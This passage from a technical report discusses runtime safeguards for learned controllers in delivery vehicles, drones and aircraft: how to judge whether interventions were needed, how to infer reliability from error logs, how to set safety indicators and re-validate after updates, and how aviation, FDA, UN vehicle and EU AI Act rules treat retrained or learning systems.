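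### Judging whether an intervention was needed

The reviewer can observe the result of a command that the monitor allows, as long as nothing else intervenes. When the monitor does intervene, it changes the result, so the reviewer has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention.

Salako and Muhammad's synthetic log contains a false alarm and a missed intervention within three decisions. The monitor first intervenes when an object is 22.4 metres away and the gap is closing at 7.3 metres per second, but a reconstruction shows that the car could safely have continued. Two decisions later, the object is 20.9 metres away and the closing speed is the same. The monitor allows the command, although the recorded data show that it should have intervened.

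Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the safeguard brakes 13 metres before a crossing cyclist's path. Without braking, the vehicle would have reached that path after 1.3 seconds. The cyclist was clear of it after 1.1 seconds, but the braking may still have been needed, since the cyclist may have kept going only because the vehicle was slowing. If the cyclist had hesitated for half a second and the vehicle had not braked, it would have hit them.

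Terrosi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by replaying recorded commands in a simulator, where they controlled everything else. On real roads, the reconstruction also has to model how other people would have reacted, and different models can give different results. The team should therefore set the rule for judging whether an intervention was needed in advance. For example, an intervention could count as needed if continuing would have broken a stated safety condition. The judgement must not use the monitor's own danger score.

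Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that the reviewers' labels are right. If some labels are doubtful, the team can mark them and repeat the calculation with each possible label.

### How merged records lead to optimistic claims

A log may contain only the number of wrong decisions, without separating false alarms from missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad asked how much this matters to an assessor who uses conservative Bayesian inference.

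In the example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the monitor makes at most about one wrong decision in 9 billion. The assessor also believes that neither kind of error can be rarer than one in a million billion. As long as the monitor makes no errors, merged and separate records support the same claim.

Suppose the monitor then makes its first error, after about 900 billion correct decisions. Confidence drops below the required 95 per cent, and the monitor needs more correct decisions to restore it. The calculation gives about 9 billion with merged records and about 10 trillion, roughly 1,000 times as many, with separate records. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would reach the first total in about 11 days and the second in about 32 years.

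The difference arises because a very low total error rate can consist of different mixes of missed hazards and false alarms. In the worst case, a monitor as good as the assessor believed would almost never miss a hazard, and nearly all its rare errors would be false alarms. A missed hazard is then strong evidence that the monitor is not that good. An assessor who knows that one error occurred, but not which kind, cannot draw this conclusion, because even a good monitor occasionally makes an error.

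If the assessor must allow that a good monitor might never make one of the two kinds of error, the gap becomes infinite. No amount of clean operation then restores the lost confidence when the records are kept separate, although it would still appear to do so if they were merged.

Salako and Muhammad also give a safe way to use an incomplete log. The assessor calculates the result for every possible division of the unclassified errors into false alarms and missed hazards, then keeps the worst result. With two unclassified errors, the assessor tries two false alarms, two missed hazards, and one of each.

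They also attribute Popov's disagreement with CBI to the CBI calculation leaving out where the vehicle drove. Their own results apply only between significant software updates or changes in operating conditions, so the log entries recording those events matter as much as the error labels.

### Indicators and triggers

Koopman and Aaron Kane, in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), define a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold that supports a claim in the safety case. (UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products.) A camera's rate of missed detections becomes an indicator only when the team states how many misses the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. If the measured value crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the team has to repair its safety argument.

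Leading indicators, such as missed detections by one sensor, can give a warning before anyone is hurt, while lagging indicators, such as collisions, measure harm that has already happened. The team also has to decide whether to judge an event on its own or together with events from the rest of the fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget that allows one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the budget allows, or it may be part of a trend that appears only in the whole fleet's records.

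The delivery vehicle's team might set these thresholds, which are illustrative:

| Claim in the safety case | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects every hazard it was designed for | One confirmed missed hazard | Stop expanding use and restore full re-validation |
| The mix of hazards is the one used to measure coverage | 25 of 150 monthly interventions involve cyclists, when 15 is normal | Restore full re-validation, starting with coverage |
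| The vehicles drive only in tested conditions | Any new road type, or more driving on wet roads than the tests assumed | Leave those conditions until full re-validation covers them |
| The brakes perform as the proof assumes | A full stop on a dry road at less than 5 m/s², or a delay above 0.2 s | Withdraw the vehicle and check the others |

In the second row, the total number of interventions can stay at 150 while the mix changes. If the true share involving cyclists were still 10 per cent, chance would produce 25 or more cyclist interventions in fewer than 1 month in 100. A team that tracked only the total would miss this change, even though the monitor might now be exposed to more of the hazards it handles badly. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn against using the rate at which human drivers take over as a measure of safety, since drivers also take over for harmless reasons and overlook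 real dangers.

Smaller deviations may deserve a milder response. *ARC-2* (2026) proposes starting with closer monitoring, a narrower area of operation and more human oversight. Under this proposal, an extreme deviation in any one measure immediately triggers mandatory re-evaluation. The paper doesn't set thresholds because it lacks calibration data, which it asks practitioners in fields such as logistics and healthcare robotics to supply. Until they do, a team has to choose thresholds from its own records and accept too many alarms rather than too few.

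Somebody also has to examine the events. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which uses BMW's Personal Pilot L3 as an example, describes a dedicated team that works around the clock to analyse every emergency manoeuvre in the customer fleet. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, 2022), a report for the UK Department for Transport, recommends combining fleet-wide trends with investigations of individual events. Trends can show that collisions with one group of road users are rising, but finding the cause requires an investigation.

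When new operating conditions trigger re-validation, the old record may still have some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses CBI to combine evidence from the new conditions with a weighted amount of the old evidence. At a weight of 0.2, for example, 100,000 clean demands in the old town would count as 20,000 in the new one. The team would have to justify the weight from what it knows about the two towns.

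### Three changes to the delivery vehicle

All figures in this example are invented. A fleet of 50 delivery vehicles has run one version of the controller for two years, or 1,200 vehicle-months, without a mishap. The safeguard uses the 13.4-metre condition, which allows for any acceleration the motor can produce. The assessor requires 95 per cent confidence and can justify a P of 92 per cent, so k is 5. That P would need very strong support for a vehicle on public streets.

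The developers first make a bounded parameter change, lowering the controller's maximum acceleration from 2 to 1.8 metres per second squared to save battery power. They leave the neural network unchanged. The safety proof carries over, as do the tests of the network's perception, the sensors and the brakes. In replay, only commands above 1.8 change directly.

The change could still cause harm. The vehicle now takes 3.65 seconds to clear a 12-metre junction from a standstill, instead of 3.46. A car approaching at 14 metres per second gets about 2.6 metres closer in the extra time. The team therefore repeats the scenarios that involve junctions and merging, tests the controller and safeguard together there, and releases the version to a few vehicles first, but it can skip the long shadow trial. If the tests give good reason to believe that the vehicle is no less safe, the assessor can give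 the 1,200 vehicle-months some credit, using the methods for counting an old version's record.

The second change is a full retraining on two years of recordings. As after any retraining, the safeguard's proofs and the brake and sensor tests still apply, but the team has to repeat all five steps of testing and measure the hazard rate, coverage and false alarms again. The old scenarios and recordings are still useful for testing.

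The old controller's clean record does not justify any period of operation for the retrained version, because nobody can show that the new version has no new failures. The record still supports the safeguard, but only for the kinds of demand the old controller produced. The team therefore starts with ten vehicles, relying on the proof and the new tests. If the first month is clean, those ten vehicle-months support 50 more, or one month for the whole fleet. If that month is also clean, the record reaches 60 vehicle-months and supports 300 more, or six months for the fleet.

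Finally, the company fits new brakes. They slow the vehicle at 6 metres per second squared instead of 5, but take effect after 0.35 seconds instead of 0.2. At 10 metres per second, the longer delay outweighs the stronger braking, and the required gap rises from 13.4 metres to 13.7. If the safeguard kept its old condition, the vehicle could hit an obstacle at about 1.9 metres per second.

The tests of the network on recorded images, the sensor's error bound, and the general proof of the switching logic still apply. The team has to measure the new brakes on dry and wet roads, with full loads and after repeated use. It then has to recompute the safe set, test recovery from its edge, and measure the controller and safeguard together again. Because the vehicle now stops harder, the team also has to reassess the risk from false alarms.

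These tests would still be necessary after ten years without an incident, because a record built with the old brakes contains no information about the new delay. The team could also re-validate the first two changes more lightly because the safeguard stayed the same. That reason does not apply here, since the brakes are part of the safeguard.

Waiting for field evidence would be slow as well as dangerous. If a vehicle brakes fully once every 1,000 kilometres, ten vehicles that each drive 100 kilometres a day will together brake fully about 30 times in a month. A test driver can do that many times in a day on a closed track with no bystanders.

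### Complacency after good years

A critic could reply that every uneventful year makes it easier to argue for fewer tests, until nobody would notice a bad update. Zhao and colleagues support this concern by noting that a falling failure rate over many versions does not mean each update was an improvement. If the version now on the road is worse than earlier ones, the trend will not show this until that version fails.

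Safety claims have also turned out to be wrong after very thorough checking. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and is sure that it fails at most once in 1,000 if that claim is wrong. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is then:

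0.99 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.01 × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−5</sup>

This is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. Operation without failures reduces that doubt slowly. An assessor who is 80 per cent confident in a pfd of 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 demands without a failure to support an expected pfd of even 1 in 10,000.

Lighter procedures can also make mistakes harder to trace. Discussing changes to the UK's assurance scheme for automated vehicles, Perren warns that less documentation leaves less of an audit trail. The same is true of software updates.

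The objection defeats a policy that reduces testing simply because the field record is good. It has less force against a policy that requires each reduction to be justified by an argument about the particular change. Under that second policy, a full retraining in the tenth year gets the same five steps as one in the first, and a missed hazard restores full testing however long the record is. The team can also put some of the effort saved on repeated tests into reviewing its logs.

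Developers who judge the logs under pressure to release may label a missed hazard as harmless. Zhao and colleagues also warn that using take-over rates as a safety measure encourages companies to improve the rate instead of the vehicle. Reviewers independent of the developers should therefore assign the labels and control the thresholds.

The team can also check how well its release testing catches faults by occasionally submitting a version with a deliberate fault, without telling the testers. If they catch all 29 of 29 such versions, the zero-failure calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 90 per cent of faults of that kind. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so a perfect score is weak grounds for cutting the tests further. If the testers miss even one planted fault, the team has good reason to restore the full set of tests.

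## Getting a changed controller approved

A team may need permission to release a changed controller even if it has good evidence that the controller is safe. Regulators generally let manufacturers make some changes without approval, but not others. Few of these rules mention retraining, so the team often has to work out how a category meant for hardware or ordinary software applies to new network weights.

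### Aircraft: minor changes, major changes and learning in use

US and EU law both divide changes to an approved aircraft design into minor and major ones. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major and normally needs the authority's approval. A change extensive enough to require an almost complete new investigation needs a new type certificate, which approves the design as a whole.

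Rounding a network's weights to save memory might count as a minor change if the developer can prove that the output hardly changes. Full retraining is much harder to defend as minor because it can alter how the aircraft flies.

The FAA intends to use its existing rules for AI except where they prove inadequate. Those rules require every aircraft system, whatever technology it uses, to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. According to slides the FAA presented in 2024, applicants must also show development assurance for the item, the system and the whole aircraft. A model that is retrained and then held fixed can therefore be approved, though slowly.

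Controllers that learn in use have no such route to approval yet, and the FAA still treats their assurance as a research topic. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* that a system that modifies its own behaviour in flight contradicts the agency's certification guidelines in many ways. The FAA plans to gain experience with lower-risk aircraft. Urban Air Mobility News quotes it as proposing experimental aircraft and small drones, which need less assurance than scheduled passenger flights.

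DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, already lets applicants offer service history as evidence if the software stayed under configuration control and the old use resembles the new one. Frequent retraining makes the first condition hard to meet. RTCA, which publishes DO-178C, also has a document, DO-395, on service history and on commercial and open-source software. In a status table, the FAA (2025) mentions a possible revision of its software guidance in connection with DO-395.

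Manufacturers of low-risk drones can demonstrate reliability in a programme of test flights. ASTM's *Revision of F3478-20 Standard Practice* (2025) is a project to update the standard for such programmes, and one of its main aims is to refine the testing a design change requires.

### EASA's limits on learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its thinking mainly in concept papers, which are non-binding guidance for applicants. The first, from December 2021, covered only models frozen at the time of approval.

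The second issue, from March 2024, limits how critical a learned component may be. Aviation gives each function an assurance level, from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA says it will initially not accept components trained on labelled examples at level A or B, and will accept those trained on unlabelled data only at level D. The issue leaves reinforcement learning, the method behind many learning controllers, to a later update.

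EASA also allows no reduction of the assurance level for items inside the learned part of a system. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes develop one component to a lower level because an independent one covers its failures. EASA's restriction appears to rule this out for a learned controller monitored by a safeguard. The safeguard may still be necessary for approval, but it does not reduce the work required on the controller.

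In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal, an AI system's required assurance level could be lowered by one step if the applicant shows that the system makes flying safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would decide each case. Applicants could also gather service experience in "shadow operations", which would give some formal standing to the shadow trials that developers already run.

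In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) warned that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It listed configuration control and performance monitoring among the evidence it expects. It also proposed that software tools used by approved aviation organisations might need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The argument for a runtime safeguard is similar, but EASA's proposal is for these tools, not for flight controls.

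Binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). SAE and EUROCAE are preparing an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which they were aiming to publish in June 2026. Its initial focus is supervised learning carried out before the system enters service, so it will not help a team whose controller learns in flight.

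### ASTM F3269: bounding a function instead of certifying it

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (current edition 2021), takes a different approach from EASA's second concept paper. It offers a runtime safeguard as an alternative to proving the controller itself. The standard calls the controller the "complex function", which can be any software or hardware that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance. Four assured components surround it: a monitor, a switch, a recovery function (the standard's term for the fallback controller) and an input manager. The input manager checks incoming data, for example by comparing independent measurements with a known model of how the aircraft behaves.

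*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind this edition of the standard. The group, which includes engineers from Boeing, the German Aerospace Center and the FAA, warns that the standard is not a way to certify complex controllers, only the safeguard that bounds them.

A runtime safeguard must meet the assurance level that the function it bounds would otherwise have needed, so using one shifts the burden of proof to the safeguard without reducing it. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, for example, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet level A.

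The designers then work out the conditions in which the safeguard can protect the aircraft. They list the conditions in which the complex function should operate, such as its range of speeds. For each one, they check that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and that a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they add it or forbid operation in that condition. The standard calls the resulting set of operating conditions "coverage", a term that does not refer here to the share of accidents prevented.

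The 2021 text sets a more modest goal than the one Cofer described, which was to change the software and sensors without recertifying the drone. According to ASTM, the update allows upgrades after initial certification so as to "minimize subsequent modifications to the certification or approval", which means some modifications may still be needed.

Suppose a delivery company certifies a drone whose learned autopilot flies at up to 20 metres per second. A retrained version that saves battery power at the same speeds stays within the conditions the safeguard covers, but one that flies at 25 metres per second does not. In the earlier example of two drones flying towards each other, the safeguard would have to take over at 305 metres instead of 254, so the company would have to change the safeguard and have it assured again.

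The standard's examples include controllers that learn in use. Mike Vukas, an FAA software specialist, contributed a design for an autopilot that learns to fly better during flight. The safeguard intervenes if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls. Another example is based on an experimental aircraft whose neural network learns how the aircraft differs from its model. Its developers have flown versions of it for two decades, with a human safety pilot as the last resort.

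These examples show that the architecture can accommodate learning in use, but not that an authority will approve it. ASTM notes that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions when it wrote the standard. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research that ended in 2024, examined runtime safeguards among other methods and still concluded that certification processes need significant advances.

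Nagarajan and colleagues mention an intermediate option from earlier work that gives the applicant partial credit for any assurance the complex function already has. This suits a team that has tested its retrained controller well but cannot meet the full standard.

### A filtering safeguard under US military airworthiness criteria

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, tried to fit a safeguard into an existing rulebook. They took a neural network controller with a barrier-function filter and compared the design with MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. These criteria assume that engineers can verify the controller directly. In simplified form, the usual argument is:

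verified controller + verified vehicle → safe vehicle

With a filter, it becomes:

simpler checks on the controller + verified filter + simpler checks on the vehicle → safe vehicle

Rowanhill and colleagues reviewed the criteria relevant to autonomous control in sections 14 and 15 of the handbook. They found two criteria that a complex or continually learning network could not practicably meet by the stated methods. One requires evaluating the software to eliminate hazardous events, and the other requires a plan to verify every function of the system.

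For these two, they wrote an assurance argument of the kind used in a safety case. The main claim is that the vehicle stays within its safety limits even if the network issues an unsafe command. The argument supports it in steps:

1. Every command from the network passes through the filter.
2. The filter passes on only commands that satisfy the safety limits.
3. A reliable algorithm can find such a command in time.
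4. Engineers have derived a correct barrier function for each limit.
5. One command can satisfy all the barrier functions at once.
6. The software and hardware carry out the design without faults.

The fifth step matters because two limits can conflict, as in the earlier case of the ground and the geofence.

The complete argument needs 51 pieces of evidence. Proofs and mathematical analysis make up the largest group, and the rest includes simulation results, expert reviews and checks that each component's guarantees match what the next one assumes. Most of the evidence that the barrier functions are correct concerns the aircraft, its actuators and disturbances such as wind, so retraining the network would not affect it. The argument also uses direct tests of the network and filter together, which the team would have to repeat.

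The filter does not fully satisfy the criterion on hazardous events, because it covers only hazards that its safety limits prevent. A network could still cause harm by wasting fuel or jamming a radio. Rowanhill and colleagues did not have time to analyse other important sections, including those on systems and control behaviour. They did not take a real aircraft through approval, so their argument sets no precedent and an airworthiness authority would still have to assess it. They cite earlier work that reached a similar result for a switching safeguard around a simple adaptive controller.

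### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

US law on medical devices deals with planned changes more directly than any aviation rule. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

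The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change in enough detail to test it. It states whether people or software will make the change, and whether every device will receive the same version.
2. **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data and keep training data apart from test data, how it will retrain the model, which results the new version must achieve, and how it will release the update and inform users.
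3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer compares the changed device with the original, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which introduced the idea, includes an example from intensive care. Software analyses a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If a retrained version achieves this under the agreed protocol, the manufacturer records the change and releases the new version.

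In a second version of the example, the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins. The plan covered only detection, so the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA before offering this feature, even if the new software is better in every respect.

Such a plan depends heavily on its test criteria. Suppose the manufacturer commits to showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that a new version misses fewer than 1 emergency in 100. It needs about 300 new recorded emergencies with no misses, by the zero-failure calculation. If the software misses one, the manufacturer needs about 470 in all, and it can enlarge the sample only if the protocol allowed for this from the start.

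Any change needs a new review if the plan does not describe it or the manufacturer cannot test it as the protocol requires. Changes to the plan itself generally need one too. The plan must also keep the device within its intended use. The maker of an insulin pump might plan to retrain the part that predicts glucose, but could not use the plan to start treating a different disease.

The FDA does not rule out software that keeps learning while in use, because a plan can cover changes the software makes automatically. Some adaptation needs no plan because the original clearance already covers it, as it did for the insulin pumps that regularly update each wearer's baseline.

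The guidance does not specify how much a safeguard counts toward approval. A manufacturer can describe an unchanged dose limit as a way to control the risks of retraining, and the FDA then judges how much it helps. The manufacturer can use patient data to retrain and test the controller, but a long record without accidents does not authorise a change that the plan left out.

### Road vehicles under UN rules

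Many countries outside North America, including the EU's members, the UK and Japan, approve vehicle types under UN regulations before manufacturers can sell them. Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates. It requires the manufacturer to run a software update management system, which the approval authority audits and certifies for up to three years at a time.

For each update, the manufacturer has to work out which systems it affects, whether it changes anything the authority relied on when approving them, and whether it adds or enables functions that the approved vehicle did not have. If the approval is unaffected, the manufacturer documents why and releases the update. Otherwise it has to go to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. The vehicle carries an identification number for the software relevant to each approval, and the manufacturer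 changes the number when an update leads to an extension or a new approval.

The delivery vehicle's three changes might fare as follows, if it were an approved road vehicle:

- Lowering the maximum acceleration could go ahead without the authority if no approved value or test result depends on it.
- The full retraining would probably need the authority's agreement, because it changes how an approved driving system behaves.
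- The new brakes would affect the approval of the braking system, whatever happened to the software.

Regulation 156 has no threshold for how much a network may change. The manufacturer judges each change first, and the authority can examine the manufacturer's reasons in an audit.

Regulation 157, the first UN rule for automated driving, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The approval authority assesses the manufacturer's safety management and tests the system on a track and on roads. The manufacturer must then monitor the system in use and report serious problems. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general. The draft also relies on a safety case and monitoring in service.

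These approvals suit software that stays fixed between releases. If each car adjusted its own driving network every day, the software number would no longer identify what the authority had approved. A manufacturer could try to get the learning process and its limits approved instead, but neither Regulation 156 nor Regulation 157 sets out how to assess such a process. A safeguard counts as part of the evidence that the vehicle is safe, but having one does not reduce the testing required after an update by any set amount.

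### Britain's scheme and American recalls

The UK passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and planned to bring it fully into effect in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, the government authorises self-driving vehicles and can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

Perren's 2022 report on change control for the British scheme covers changes to the scheme's own rules, not approval of a manufacturer's update. It proposes six steps: plan the change, assess its impact, review it, test it, put it into effect and monitor the result. Data from vehicles in use would often start the process. If many rule violations happened near zebra crossings, for example, the regulator could require more tests with pedestrians there before approving any vehicle.

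Perren recommends that the regulator first check whether the problem lies in the rules or in one manufacturer's failure to follow them. The same problem in several manufacturers' vehicles points to a gap in the rules. A problem in one fleet can still justify changing the rules if other fleets could foreseeably develop it.

Field evidence can add to a team's work as well as reduce it. A manufacturer with a clean record may have to revise its safety case because of accidents in another manufacturer's vehicles. Perren also warns that new requirements could lead manufacturers to rush a redesign and make their vehicles less safe.

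In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards, which contain no general test of driving software. Manufacturers can usually retrain a driving network and send the new version to their cars without asking the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Some states add their own controls, such as the permits California requires for driverless vehicles.

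Federal oversight comes mainly after a software change is released. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer a remedy, which may be another software update, as in Waymo's school bus recall. NHTSA does not have to approve that update before release either.

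Under this system, federal law does not prevent a car from learning in use. No approval is required, so neither a safeguard nor a good record can qualify a car for an exemption. The safeguard and the record may both matter after an accident, when investigators ask whether the software was defective.

### "Substantial modification" under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

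Under an express exemption in the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act itself specifies much less about what the description and tests must contain.

Suppose a manufacturer states that its glucose controller may adjust seven parameters within fixed ranges, and tests the controller across those ranges. Adjustments within the ranges would be exempt. If the manufacturer later adds an eighth parameter, it has to check whether the change affects compliance. It could not rely on a statement that the controller "may improve over time", because that doesn't specify any changes in advance.

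The Act also requires providers of such systems to address feedback loops, in which biased output becomes input for further learning. This could happen in the insulin pump that learns from doses its own limits have reduced.

These rules do not apply directly to aircraft or approved road vehicles. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes the rules for those sectors, and EASA's November 2025 proposal is a response to this obligation. The requirements cover matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, but not the duty to repeat the assessment, which is in another part of the Act. An aircraft manufacturer therefore still has to decide whether retraining the controller is a minor or major change under aviation law.

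The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. The original text set 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so a manufacturer has to check the latest amended text before planning a release around them. A high-risk system already on the market before the rules apply generally comes under them only after a significant change to its design, and retraining could be such a change.

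### Where field evidence helps

None of these rules specifies how much a given number of safe hours or kilometres reduces the testing required after a model change. The "no worse than existing system" calculation could provide that figure, but a team that uses it has to persuade the regulator to accept both the method and the beliefs that go into it.

| Rules | Change that needs fresh approval | Learning in use | Credit for a safeguard | Use of a field record |
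|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and EU aviation | Any change with an appreciable effect on airworthiness | No established route | ASTM F3269 aims for fewer changes to the certification; the authority decides | Can support an application; no set amount |
| FDA | Significant change outside the authorised plan | Possible within the plan or the original clearance | Can support the impact assessment | Can supply data for planned tests; the plan sets the amount |
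| UN vehicle rules | Update that affects an approved system | No method for assessing it | Part of the safety evidence | Mainly reveals problems; no set reduction in testing |
| US federal vehicle rules | None before release | Not prohibited | None needed before release | Can trigger a recall |
| EU AI Act | Unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of purpose | Allowed if the provider determined the changes in advance | Can support the assessment | Monitoring after sale is compulsory; no set reduction in testing |
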